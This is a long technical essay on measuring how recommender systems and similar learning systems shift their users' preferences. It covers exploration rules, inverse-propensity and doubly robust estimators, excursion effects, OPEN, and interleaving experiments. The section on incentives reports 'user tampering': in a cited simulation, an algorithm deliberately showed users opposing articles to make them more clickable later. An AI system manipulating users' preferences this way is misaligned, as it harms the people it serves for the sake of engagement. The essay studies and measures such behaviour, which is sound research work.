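# Using randomized exploration to measure how learning systems shift their users' preferences

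## What systems randomize, and what it means to shift a preference

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines recommender systems as algorithms that take a large set of items and pick the few that a user will see. Examples include the YouTube home page and the Facebook feed. Many recommenders make part of that choice at random so that their operators can learn how people respond to items the system would otherwise have passed over. Operators also assign users at random to different versions of a system to see which does better. Experiments need this kind of randomness, so it might also help measure how far a system has changed what its users want, compared with what they would have wanted under a different system. The same question applies to AI assistants, which compose answers instead of picking posts.

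### How a recommender chooses, and why it explores

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its For You feed (X, 2026). The system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from other accounts, then discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each post, including liking, replying and blocking. The system scores each post by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. It then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

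The weights are easy to change. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), X used to weight a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 lowered the reply weight to 5. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose what to show a user, given that user's history, so feeds with the old and new weights follow different policies.

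A policy that always shows the highest-scoring items produces no evidence about the rest. If a new item scores low because it has no record, nobody sees it, and it never gets one. A system's *exploration traffic* is the share of its outputs that it chooses partly at random in order to learn from the response. *PinDCO* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Pinterest chooses among versions of an advertisement, gives further reasons for exploring: the versions often differ too subtly for a model to judge them from content alone, and users' preferences keep shifting.

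*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024), which reports experiments at YouTube, uses "exploration" more broadly, to cover both identifying interests that the system did not know about and introducing users to new ones. Only introducing a new interest changes the user, so exploration traffic can cause some of the change that a researcher might hope to measure with it.

### Rules for exploring

Pinterest uses the simplest rule, *epsilon-greedy*. With $n$ versions of an ad available, the system shows the highest-scoring version with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and each of the others with probability $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. If there are five versions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the highest-scoring version appears 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a slightly different form in which the random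 draw includes the highest-scoring version too, which changes these figures to 92% and 2%. Anyone who uses the log afterwards needs the exact probability with which the system chose the output it showed, called that output's *propensity*. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) includes the propensity in each log entry, along with the context, the action and the reward.

Under *Thompson sampling*, the amount of exploration depends on how much data the system has. For each item, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the item's true success rate, and this distribution narrows as data accumulate. At every decision, the algorithm draws one number from each distribution, shows the item with the highest draw, and updates that item's distribution with the user's response. An item's propensity is the probability that its draw is the highest.

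Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, show how much the starting distribution matters. They work at the gaming platform Roblox, where the items are thumbnails, the pictures that advertise a game. A common default treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a new thumbnail. If its only competitor has had 1,000 views and 50 plays, the competitor's draws fall close to 5%, and the new thumbnail beats it about 95% of the time. This continues until the next update, which may be hours away in a large system. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the probability that a new thumbnail beats the current best, then calculate a starting distribution that produces it. In a live test, they set targets of 3% and 10%.

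*Upper-confidence-bound* rules choose items without randomizing. They add to each item's average score a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about that score, then show the item with the highest total. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) classifies such rules as deterministic. The same history always leads to the same choice, so the item shown had a propensity of 1 and every other item had 0, and the log contains no information about how the user would have responded to the others. The standard methods of off-policy evaluation, which estimate how one policy would perform from data logged under another, therefore cannot be used.

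Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that large industrial systems are often deterministic, because choosing randomly among an enormous number of possible rankings is inefficient and risky. We therefore can't assume that every large platform has usable propensities.

All of these rules come from the theory of *multi-armed bandits*, which treats each item as a slot machine with an unknown payout. The classical version assumes that payouts stay fixed, which for a recommender means that a user's liking for an item does not change. Leqi and colleagues tested this assumption on crowdworkers who read and rated comics, and found that it failed in under half an hour. Engineers therefore collect much of their exploration data with algorithms whose basic theory does not account for recommendations changing users'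 preferences.

### Outputs, lists and people

Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling randomize *single outputs*. A user may get a random ad and then, ten minutes later, the system's top-ranked ad, so the log can be used to compare people's immediate responses to different ads. But over a month, all users have been under the same policy, including its random part, so there is no group under a different policy to compare them with.

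In *interleaving*, the operator merges the rankings that two policies would produce for a user into one *mixed list*, partly randomizing the order, and counts which policy's items the user picks. This compares the policies efficiently because each user judges both, but it also means that both policies act on the same person.

An ordinary A/B test randomizes *people*, assigning each user to one version for the whole test. This is the only design in which different people build up different histories under different policies. But a later gap between the groups doesn't necessarily mean that the people have changed, because the system may have learned more in one group than in the other. *PIE* (2023), a study of exploration in a large recommender, separates these two effects with four groups of users. One group saw exploratory content and had a recommender that learned from the results, one only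 saw the content, one only had the better-informed recommender, and one had neither. Exploratory content alone, without the system learning from it, raised the number of strong connections between users and creators by 0.55%.

The unit of randomization is not always clear from a phrase like "online experiment". Zhao and colleagues randomized by game, because all the users of a game contribute to the same training data. A player who visits several games may encounter several versions of the algorithm, so the test has no group of people who were kept on a single version.

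### The quantity nobody observes

Take X's two reply weights again. Call the feed with a weight of 13.5 policy A and the feed with a weight of 5 policy B, and fix a date H, say six months from now. A given user would have certain preferences at H after six months of A, and perhaps different ones after six months of B. The *induced preference shift* of A relative to B is the difference:

$$\Delta = u_H(A) - u_H(B)$$

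Statisticians call $u_H(A)$ and $u_H(B)$ *potential outcomes*, one for each thing that might have happened to the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use the same idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* when they ask what a user's preferences at time H would be if a company deployed a new policy.

$\Delta$ is the difference between the user's preference at date H under A and under B, not the change over time. Suppose the user's appetite for political quarrels, on a ten-point scale, is 4 today and would reach 7 by date H under A and 6 under B. It would grow by three points under A, but it would grow by two under B, so the induced shift is one point. The shift would be different if A were compared with some other policy, so its size is defined only relative to a stated baseline.

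Nobody observes both terms, because each user spends the six months on either A or B. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average of $\Delta$, but not its value for each user. If chance alone decides who gets A, the two groups start out alike apart from sampling error, so the difference between their average preferences at H estimates the average of $\Delta$. This average can be zero even though every user has shifted, for example if A moves half of its users two points up and the other half two points down, relative to B. Comparing how widely preferences spread in the two groups would often reveal this, but it would not identify which users moved in which direction.

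Worse, nobody observes even one of the terms directly. Researchers infer preferences from choices, ratings or survey answers, and each route needs an assumption about how the visible thing depends on the hidden one. Carroll and colleagues represent a preference as a list of numbers $u$ that assigns a value $u \cdot x$ to any item $x$. In their simulations, the chance that a user picks an item from the list on offer is proportional, for equally common items, to

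$$e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the user acts on those values. Given this formula, one can work backwards from choices to preferences. But only the product of $\beta$ and $u$ enters it. A user whose likes and dislikes have all grown stronger and a user who has merely become more consistent will produce the same choices, unless something other than the choices settles what $\beta$ is. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, because no one has the true preferences of real users to check an estimate against.

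### Preference, click, belief, habit and mood

Suppose a man plans his weeknight dinners with a recipe app. In January he rarely taps on ramen, and by June he taps on it twice a week. The tap is a *click*, and it may depend more on the picture's place at the top of the screen than on anything about him. Perhaps a *belief* has changed, and he still wants a quick dinner but now thinks ramen takes twenty minutes instead of two hours. It may be *habit*, if he opens the app on the train and taps the first noodle dish without thinking. Or a cold, tiring week may have put him in a passing *mood* for soup. His *preference* has changed if he would now rather have ramen than the curry he used to choose, when he knows what both dishes involve and is in an ordinary frame of mind.

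The research literature uses the word "preference" more loosely than this. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues concede that what they call a preference is a stand-in for whatever drives behavior at a given instant, and that it is ill suited to long-term preferences. Two studies that report a "preference shift" may therefore have found quite different things.

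### Why a system might gain from shifting its users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, or because strong tastes bring more engagement than lukewarm ones. A system rewarded for engagement over months can likewise increase its reward by moving users toward those preferences, even if no engineer intended it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*, in which recommendations alter a user's interests and the altered interests produce more clicks later. A system that maximizes only the next click has no incentive to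 shift preferences this way, though it may still do so as a side effect.

The evidence that learning algorithms exploit such opportunities comes from simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained an algorithm to recommend 30 political articles in sequence to simulated users, who became more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. With left-wing users, it first tested their reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles. This lost clicks at first but later gained them, because the users responded more strongly to left-wing articles. The algorithm exploited every type of user except the centrist. This shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy where one exists, but the researchers had built one into the simulation. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is *present* and one that a system *pursues*. In 2022 Carroll and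 colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had not yet been measured.

Some researchers propose reweighting the exploration logs that companies already keep to estimate how users' preferences would have developed under another policy. A slower and more expensive method is to keep random groups of users on one version each for months, then compare what the groups want. Other researchers want outsiders, rather than the companies, to run the experiments. Sceptics reply that none of these methods can reveal a change in preference from behavior, since a changed click or rating always has another possible explanation.

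## The case that existing exploration logs are enough

The proposal that takes the least work needs no new experiment. A platform that explores has already shown people random items, and it may have recorded the probability of showing each one. Its logs also record what users do afterward. If a recipe app randomly showed a ramen dish to one user and not to another in March, their behavior in April can serve as the outcome, including what they search for and what they pick from an ordinary menu. If those later choices reflect what people want, the platform has been running millions of small experiments on its users' preferences for years and only has to analyze them.

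### Reweighting a log

Suppose the app randomly shows ramen on 10% of visits and curry on 90%, and its operator wants to know how often people would tap if it showed each dish half the time. Among 1,000 logged visits, the 100 with ramen drew 20 taps and the 900 with curry drew 90. The overall tap rate is 11%, but this doesn't represent the new policy because the app would show ramen more often than it did in the log.

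*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects for this. It weights each outcome by the item's probability under the new policy divided by its propensity in the log. A ramen visit gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a curry visit gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The 20 ramen taps then count as 100 and the 90 curry taps as 50, so the estimate for the new policy is 150 taps per 1,000 visits, or 15%.

In general, let $x$ be the context (what the system knows about the user and the moment), $a$ the item shown and $y$ the outcome. Write $p(a \mid x)$ for the propensity under the logging policy, which produced the data, and $q(a \mid x)$ for the item's probability under the target policy, which the analyst wants to evaluate. The estimate from $n$ log entries is

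$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(a_i \mid x_i)}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\, y_i$$

To see why this is right on average, take one context and let $m(x,a)$ be the mean outcome when the system shows item $a$ there. Item $a$ turns up in the log with probability $p(a \mid x)$, so the expected weighted outcome is

$$\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\frac{q(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\, m(x,a) = \sum_a q(a \mid x)\, m(x,a)$$

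The propensities cancel, leaving the average outcome under the target policy. The derivation requires no theory of how users behave, but it does require *support*, meaning that the logging policy must give a nonzero probability to every item the target policy might show.

Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied them to ads on the search engine Bing and derived the formula for any quantity that can be computed from the log. Bing places an ad above the search results only if the ad's score clears a threshold. The team multiplied the thresholds by a random number on each page, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and recorded 22 million pages over five weeks. They used this log to estimate what would have happened with different thresholds. On a separate set of pages, they lowered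 the thresholds by about 18%, and the number of ads, the number of clicks and the revenue closely matched the estimates.

The randomization slightly raised the number of prominent ads but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. The team could also use the same log to answer questions it had not designed the experiment for, such as what would happen if the threshold varied with the search query. An A/B test would require a working version of each proposed change and, by the team's account, would typically take a couple of months.

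This is good evidence that reweighting works for immediate responses, but it isn't evidence about changes in users, because Bottou and colleagues randomized pages without regard to who was viewing them. They chose this deliberately because they wanted to know what other thresholds would have done if users and advertisers had not reacted. They knew that users do react, and warned that too many irrelevant ads can train people to ignore ads altogether, but they judged it practically impossible to model several weeks of such effects at once.

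### Adding a prediction model

Weighted estimates can be noisy because a few entries count so heavily. In the recipe example, a tenth of the visits supply two thirds of the estimated taps. The *direct method* avoids weights by training a model to predict the outcome for every item in every context, then averaging the predictions over the items that the target policy would show. It is usually less noisy, but any error in the model directly affects the estimate.

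Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combined the two for systems of this kind, adapting a technique that statisticians had developed for incomplete data. If $\hat y(x,a)$ is the model's prediction, the *doubly robust* estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a q(a \mid x_i)\,\hat y(x_i,a) + \frac{q(a_i \mid x_i)}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\bigl(y_i - \hat y(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

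The inner sum is the direct method. The remaining term corrects it by weighting the gap between what the log recorded and what the model predicted. Suppose a model predicts tap rates of 16% for ramen and 10% for curry, and therefore 13% for the half-and-half policy. The 100 ramen visits drew four more taps than predicted. With a weight of 5, these add 20 taps per 1,000 visits, or two percentage points, so the estimate is again 15%.

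The result is right on average if either the propensities or the model is correct. If the propensities are correct, the weighted gaps cancel the model's errors. If the model is correct, the gaps average zero whatever their weights. A good model also reduces noise because it leaves smaller gaps for the weights to magnify. This supports the case for exploration logs, because a platform chooses its own propensities and so should already know them. But Dudík and colleagues caution that engineering constraints in complex systems such as web search rarely allow perfect knowledge of the propensities.

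### Missing and tiny propensities

Tanaka and colleagues found that methods that rely on random logging suffer severe bias on deterministic systems. *Beyond IPS* (2026) proposes a way to compare candidate policies in advertising systems that lack logged propensities. Its analysis assumes that the response to a given ad impression has the same distribution under the old and new policies. This is reasonable when choosing between ad rankers, but it rules out a policy that changes how people respond.

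Where propensities exist but are very small, the weights become very large. Bottou and colleagues deal with this by setting the largest weights to zero and calculating how much the discarded part could have changed the estimate. Their method produces two intervals, one for uncertainty due to too little data and one for uncertainty due to too little exploration. If the second is wide, more data of the same kind will not help much, and the platform has to randomize differently.

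The usefulness of an exploration log depends heavily on how it randomizes. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a target policy that picks at random among a user's ten best. If the log comes from uniform randomization over the whole catalogue, only about one entry in a thousand shows an item that the target policy would show. When the log instead randomized among the ten items with the highest estimated appeal, a thousand entries gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 uniform ones. They also show that if the designer knows the target policy and the response rates in advance, a well-chosen log can in principle give a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself in an A/B test.

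These results concern immediate responses from a user population whose makeup does not change. A log concentrated on what each user already likes will also contain little about what happens when a system introduces people to something else. An operator who wants to measure preference shifts might therefore need a different and more expensive log than the one that is best for predicting clicks.

### From visits to people

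The formulas so far treat every visit as a fresh draw from the population. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, which describes work at the software company Adobe, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object that this makes a returning user look like a new one each time. Dudík and colleagues similarly contrast medicine, where today's treatment changes the patient's state tomorrow, with their own setting, where earlier actions don't affect later contexts. Measuring preference shifts means measuring that effect of earlier actions on later contexts.

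A policy acts on a person through a sequence of recommendations, so the weight has to cover the sequence. For $T$ recommendations it is a product:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q(a_t \mid x_t)}{p(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

Weighting each user's later outcome by $w$ still gives the right answer on average, but the estimate can have high variance. For example, with ten items, an epsilon of 0.1 and a random draw that covers all ten, each item other than the top-ranked one has a propensity of 0.01. If the policy being evaluated shows one of those nine items three times in a row, the log matches it for one user in a million ($0.01^3$), and that user gets a weight of one million.

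With a million users, the expected number of matches is one. If the true rate of some later choice is 5%, the estimate will be zero about 95% of the time and 100% or more otherwise. The estimates would average 5% over many such logs, but a platform has only one log. It would need ten billion users to get 10,000 matches, which is more than the world's population.

Theocharous and colleagues usually use a version that reduces noise by weighting each response only for the recommendations up to that point. This helps when adding up clicks along the way, but not when measuring a preference after all the recommendations, because that requires the full product.

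The problem is much milder for policies that stay close to the logging policy. Suppose the target policy only doubles one item's probability, from 0.01 to 0.02, and scales down the rest. A common rule of thumb estimates how many unweighted users would be equally informative by dividing the number of users by the average squared weight. After 100 recommendations each, a million users are equivalent to about 366,000 unweighted users. After 1,000 recommendations each, or about six months at five or six a day, they are equivalent to about 43. So it may be possible to evaluate a small change from logs over a few weeks, but it becomes hard over half a year.

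### The effect of one random exposure

A more modest use of the log is to estimate how one random exposure affects a later choice. Researchers in mobile health have developed statistical methods for this in *micro-randomized trials*, in which an app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each participant a prompt. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of BariFit, a trial with people who had undergone weight-loss surgery. Every morning for 112 days, the app had an even chance of sending a reminder to keep a food log, and the researchers recorded whether the participant kept it that day.

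Even if the trial sends a reminder each morning with probability one half, the chance that a participant receives one on all 112 mornings is about $2 \times 10^{-34}$, so reweighting the data cannot evaluate a policy of daily reminders. Qian and colleagues instead define a *causal excursion effect*, which compares sending and not sending the reminder at one moment, after the trial's usual randomization has decided all the earlier ones. An "excursion" is a brief departure from the trial's own policy.

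Their outcome follows soon after the prompt. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the idea to an outcome $Y$ measured at the end of the trial:

$$\tau_t = E[\,Y \text{ if exposed at } t\,] - E[\,Y \text{ if not exposed at } t\,]$$

The usual randomization applies before and after moment $t$. Qian used this to reanalyze HeartSteps, a trial of suggestions to be physically active. Suggestions sent early in the study affected habits at its end more than suggestions sent late, even though more time had passed since the early ones. This analysis of real people is close to what advocates of exploration logs have in mind, but the outcome was a habit rather than a preference, and the randomization was designed for research.

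For a recommender the numbers are now manageable. With a million users and a propensity of 0.01, a single decision exposes 10,000 people to a given item. If 5% of them later click on something similar, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The unexposed group is so large that it adds almost nothing to this. An experiment with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect can find one of about 2.8 standard errors, here 0.6 points. One picture of ramen would have to raise the later click rate from 5% to 5.6%, which seems a lot to ask of it. By pooling 100 such decisions the platform could get down to about 0.06 points, provided that the effects were alike and the estimates roughly independent. A large platform could probably detect quite faint traces of single exposures.

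### Why single effects do not add up

It is tempting to measure the effect of one exposure and multiply by the number of exposures under the policy of interest. This works only if exposures do not interact. Qian gives an example in which they do, because prompts sent in succession wear people out. Let each exposure raise the outcome by $\beta$, and let each pair of consecutive exposures take away $\alpha$. If the log exposes people with probability $p$, an exposure in the middle of the sequence has a measured effect of

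$$\tau = \beta - 2\alpha p$$

because it may have a neighbor on either side. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 point and $\alpha$ is 0.6. In a log with $p = 0.01$, the measured effect is 0.988 points. Adding up the effects of 30 exposures in a row predicts a rise of nearly 30 points. The true rise is 30 minus 29 times 0.6, or 12.6 points. And if the log had exposed people half the time, the same people and the same item would have given a measured effect of only 0.4.

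Exposures can also reinforce each other, and for preference shifts this may be the more worrying case. For example, an interest in ramen might take hold only after three exposures in a row, and then raise later ramen choices by 10 points. If each exposure in the log had a 1% chance, a given exposure would almost never occur alongside the other two. The measured effect of a single exposure would be about 0.003 points, roughly 200 times smaller than the 0.6 points detectable for a single decision. A policy that showed ramen every evening would produce the full 10-point increase, which could not have been predicted from the analysis of single exposures.

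An excursion effect is still useful for deciding on small adjustments. According to *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026), it indicates whether delivering a treatment more or less often than the trial's policy did would improve the outcome. It therefore gives the slope at the current policy. Bottou and colleagues similarly proposed estimating how a very small change to the ad system would shift the balance it had reached with its users and advertisers. They worked out the method for advertisers but left the experiments on users' reactions to be designed. Two quite different feeds are much further apart than this, so the slope at the current policy may be a poor guide to the induced preference shift between them over six months.

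### Forecasting later outcomes

Recent work on off-policy evaluation has tried to estimate longer-term outcomes without long sequences of weights. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) starts from the common practice of predicting a long-term outcome from early signals such as clicks and likes. This requires *surrogacy*, meaning that the early signals capture everything about an item that matters for the later outcome. Clickbait violates this assumption because it may draw as many clicks as a good recommendation and then drive people away.

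Their method, LOPE, splits the expected long-term outcome into a part that the early signals predict and a part that depends on the item itself:

$$E[\,y \mid x,a,s\,] = g(x,s) + h(x,a,s)$$

where $s$ stands for the early signals. It estimates $g$ by reweighting the signals instead of the items. Many items lead to the same signals, so these weights vary less. A prediction model takes care of $h$.

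Researchers tested LOPE with real users of a music streaming service. About four million people received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in 2023, and the researchers tried to predict third-week streams from earlier logs and first-week data. LOPE's predictions were the closest to the measured result for all three policies. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 9 to 15% larger than LOPE's, so the gain was consistent but modest.

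Three weeks is short for a change of taste, and the outcome was listening, which may change for many reasons besides taste. The formula also attributes the long-term outcome to a single recommendation, although in the historical log the baseline policy chose the recommendations that followed. Like the excursion effect, LOPE therefore doesn't capture what three weeks of different recommendations do to a listener.

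Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, estimate how a policy would perform in the future when behavior changes over time. To predict performance next December, for example, their estimator gives weight to log entries that share features with the target date, such as the season or the day of the week, and uses a model for the rest. It outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and real recommendation data. But it handles changes that happen regardless of what the system does. It can account for people wanting more soup in winter, but it isn't designed to estimate how much more soup they would want after an autumn of soup recommendations.

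### OPEN: learning the rule of change

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) addresses changes that the system itself causes. The paper's example is a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both walking and running. On any given day running looks better, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will keep recommending it.

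Their method, OPEN, divides time into episodes, such as days. It makes two main assumptions. One is support, as before. The other is that any change in performance from one episode to the next follows a fixed rule. A target policy's current performance must be enough to predict its performance in the next episode, given the policy the system follows in the meantime.

1. For each past episode $i$, it reweights the log to estimate $J_i$, the performance that the target policy would have had in that episode.
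2. It reweights a second time. The change between episodes $i$ and $i+1$ came from the logging policy's actions, so OPEN multiplies the estimate for $i+1$ by the weight of the actions in episode $i$. This gives, on average, the performance that would have followed if the target policy had been in charge in both.
3. It fits a regression that predicts each episode's performance from the one before. The estimates of $J_i$ are noisy, and noise in the input of a regression pulls the fitted slope towards zero, which would hide the trend. OPEN therefore first predicts each estimate from the previous episode's estimate, and uses the smoothed value as the input.
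4. It applies the fitted rule repeatedly to forecast performance under the target policy.

The advantage is that the weights cover only two neighboring episodes, no matter how far ahead the forecast goes. If each episode contained one recommendation, the three-in-a-row policy from the ten-item example would match the log in one in 10,000 pairs of episodes, even for a forecast of 300 recommendations. With longer episodes, the weights multiply within each episode, so the earlier problem returns.

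In the robot simulation, the robot mostly walked under the logging policy and ran more often under the target policy. OPEN predicted from the log that performance would fall faster under the target policy. Chandak and colleagues also tested OPEN on a simulated car whose engine wears out, a type 1 diabetes simulator and a model of air ambulance dispatch, with 30 trials for each setting. OPEN generally predicted future performance with less bias than a method that ignores change and a method that attributes all change to outside causes. Its estimates were sometimes still very noisy when change was fast, and none of the tests involved real users.

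The fixed rule is a strong assumption for people. Two groups might both choose ramen 5% of the time, one because its members have just discovered it and the other because they are tired of it. Their future choices will differ even though their current performance is the same. OPEN can use several past episodes instead of one, which would distinguish a group whose rate is rising from one whose rate is falling, but not groups with similar records and different reasons for them. OPEN also forecasts whatever the analyst has defined as performance. If that is clicks on the system's own recommendations, the forecast mixes changes in the users with differences in what the system shows them.

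### A learned model of preference change

Carroll and colleagues estimate preference shifts without using weights. Their estimator learns from a record of the lists users saw and the items they chose. It assumes a known formula linking preferences to choices, but not one for how preferences change.

A neural network reads a user's history and produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice formula turns this into a prediction of which item the user will pick from the next list. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices users actually made. To forecast the effect of a new policy, the method has the policy produce a list, draws a choice from the model's prediction, adds both to the user's history, and repeats. Many such runs give a distribution of preferences at date H. Subtracting the results for one policy from those for another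 would estimate the induced shift.

The test used 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and the rest for validation. The simulated users followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold, given what they expect to be offered. The network predicted preferences nearly as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It also did well when the researchers supplied a somewhat wrong choice formula. The wrong formula made its predictions of choices worse too, which is helpful because a company could observe that with real users.

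A harder test was to predict how preferences would develop under a policy that had not produced any of the training data. Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks its lists at random, and the predicted path for 1,000 users resembled the true one. (They also used the model to compare policies and penalize shifts outside a "safe" range, and there some of its estimates were well off, though it ranked the policies correctly.)

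This is the most direct attempt to estimate an induced preference shift from logs, and it avoids the exploding weights. It is in effect the direct method applied to sequences, and it has the same weakness. A neural network will produce a confident forecast even when the log contains too few matching histories, whereas reweighting makes the problem visible through very wide intervals. Carroll and colleagues rely on training data from many diverse policies, and they expect real users, whose preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, to require much more data and more varied data. Exploration traffic would add variety, but mostly as isolated random items, with few examples of people who had spent months with a very different feed.

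They suggest that a model that predicts users' behavior correctly would deserve more trust as a guide to their preferences. For a policy very different from any in the log, a company could only check the model's predictions by keeping some users on that policy long enough to compare the predictions with what those users chose.

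## What interleaving experiments can and cannot compare

Keeping people on one policy takes months. Interleaving is much quicker, and companies that run search engines and recommenders often use it to compare two *rankers*, the parts of a policy that put items in order. Users pick from a list that mixes both rankers' items, and their choices can be used to measure their current preferences, even with few users. However, interleaving can't show whether one of the rankers created those preferences.

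### A draft between two rankings

Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims introduced *team-draft interleaving* in 2008. It works like two captains taking turns to pick players. Suppose a recipe app has two rankers, each with five dishes to suggest for tonight:

| Position | Ranker A | Ranker B | Mixed list | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramen | Curry | Ramen | A |
| 2 | Curry | Tacos | Curry | B |
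| 3 | Tacos | Pizza | Tacos | B |
| 4 | Omelette | Ramen | Omelette | A |
| 5 | Chili | Salad | Chili | A |

In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first. That ranker adds its highest-ranked dish that isn't on the list yet, and then the other does the same. Here A wins the first toss and adds ramen, and B adds curry. B wins the second toss and adds tacos. A's second and third choices are already on the list, so it adds omelette. A wins the third toss and adds chili, which fills the list.

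The app records which ranker supplied each dish. If the user taps curry and tacos, B gets two credits and A gets none, so B wins this search. The analyst counts each ranker's wins over many searches and tests whether they differ from an even split. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used this method to compare every pair among five recommenders on GESIS Search, a platform for finding research data and literature.

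The coin tosses make each ranker equally likely to go first, so neither gains an advantage from position. For example, a user who always taps the top dish gives both rankers the same credit on average.

They also add some noise. Both rankers would have added tacos in the second round, and B got the credit only because it won the toss. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that avoids this. It tosses the coin once per search, and if both rankers would add the same item in a round, neither gets credit for it. With A going first, the list would be ramen (A), curry (B), tacos (neither), omelette (A) and pizza (B). This loses a little information, since B ranked tacos higher than A did, but Zhang and colleagues found that such cases caused no problems in production.

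Interleaving identifies the better of two rankers more reliably than it measures the difference between them. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) uses a three-document example to prove that the expected result of team-draft interleaving can differ from the true difference in click rates.

### Why so few users are enough

In an ordinary A/B test, much of the noise comes from differences between people. Suppose users of the recipe app tap ten dishes a week on average, with a standard deviation of ten, because some people browse constantly and others hardly at all. Ranker B would raise the average to 10.2. As before, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be reliably detectable, which requires

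$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2 \times 10^2}{0.2^2} = 39{,}200$$

users in each group, or 78,400 in all.

If every user instead gets a mixed list, A's half draws about 5 taps per user and B's half about 5.1, a difference of only 0.1. But a heavy user who taps 40 times gives roughly 20 taps to each ranker, and a light user who taps twice gives roughly one to each, so differences in how much users tap overall nearly cancel out. If each tap is close to a fair coin toss between the rankers, the variance of a user's difference is about equal to the average number of taps, or 10. The test then needs about 7,900 users, a tenth as many as before.

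The gains that companies report are larger. At Airbnb, where people typically travel only twice a year and may search for days before booking, Zhang and colleagues found that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test for similar statistical power. They also tested a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. Interleaving detected the harm to bookings with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, which uses a different way of merging the lists, reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity from ten experiments. The delivery company DoorDash found gains of 34 to 109 times in five experiments, and lists a gain of about 100 times for Netflix.

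Part of the extra gain may come from how people read lists. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) shows that interleaving makes fewer errors than A/B testing when users decide whether to leave a list based on how relevant its items are. For example, a user who stops at the first appealing dish might tap once in an A/B test, whichever ranker produced her list. In a mixed list, her tap counts only for the ranker that supplied the dish.

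DoorDash increased its gains to between 282 and 545 times by also discarding data that could not separate the rankers, such as items both would have chosen and occasions when the user took no action. These figures are for DoorDash's own measures, and the gain for click-through rate was about half that for completed orders.

### Agreement with ordinary tests

In *Interleaved Online Testing in Large-Scale Systems*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2023) compared 75 interleaving experiments at Amazon with A/B tests of the same changes. The two sets of results were correlated, and they disagreed on which ranker was better about as often as would be expected from random error alone. For one new ranker, the researchers used interleaving to predict a 0.32% fall in a user metric (95% interval 0.21% to 0.43%). The A/B test measured a 0.15% fall, with an interval from a 0.42% fall to a 0.12% rise. Interleaving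 used 1.15% as many samples as the A/B test.

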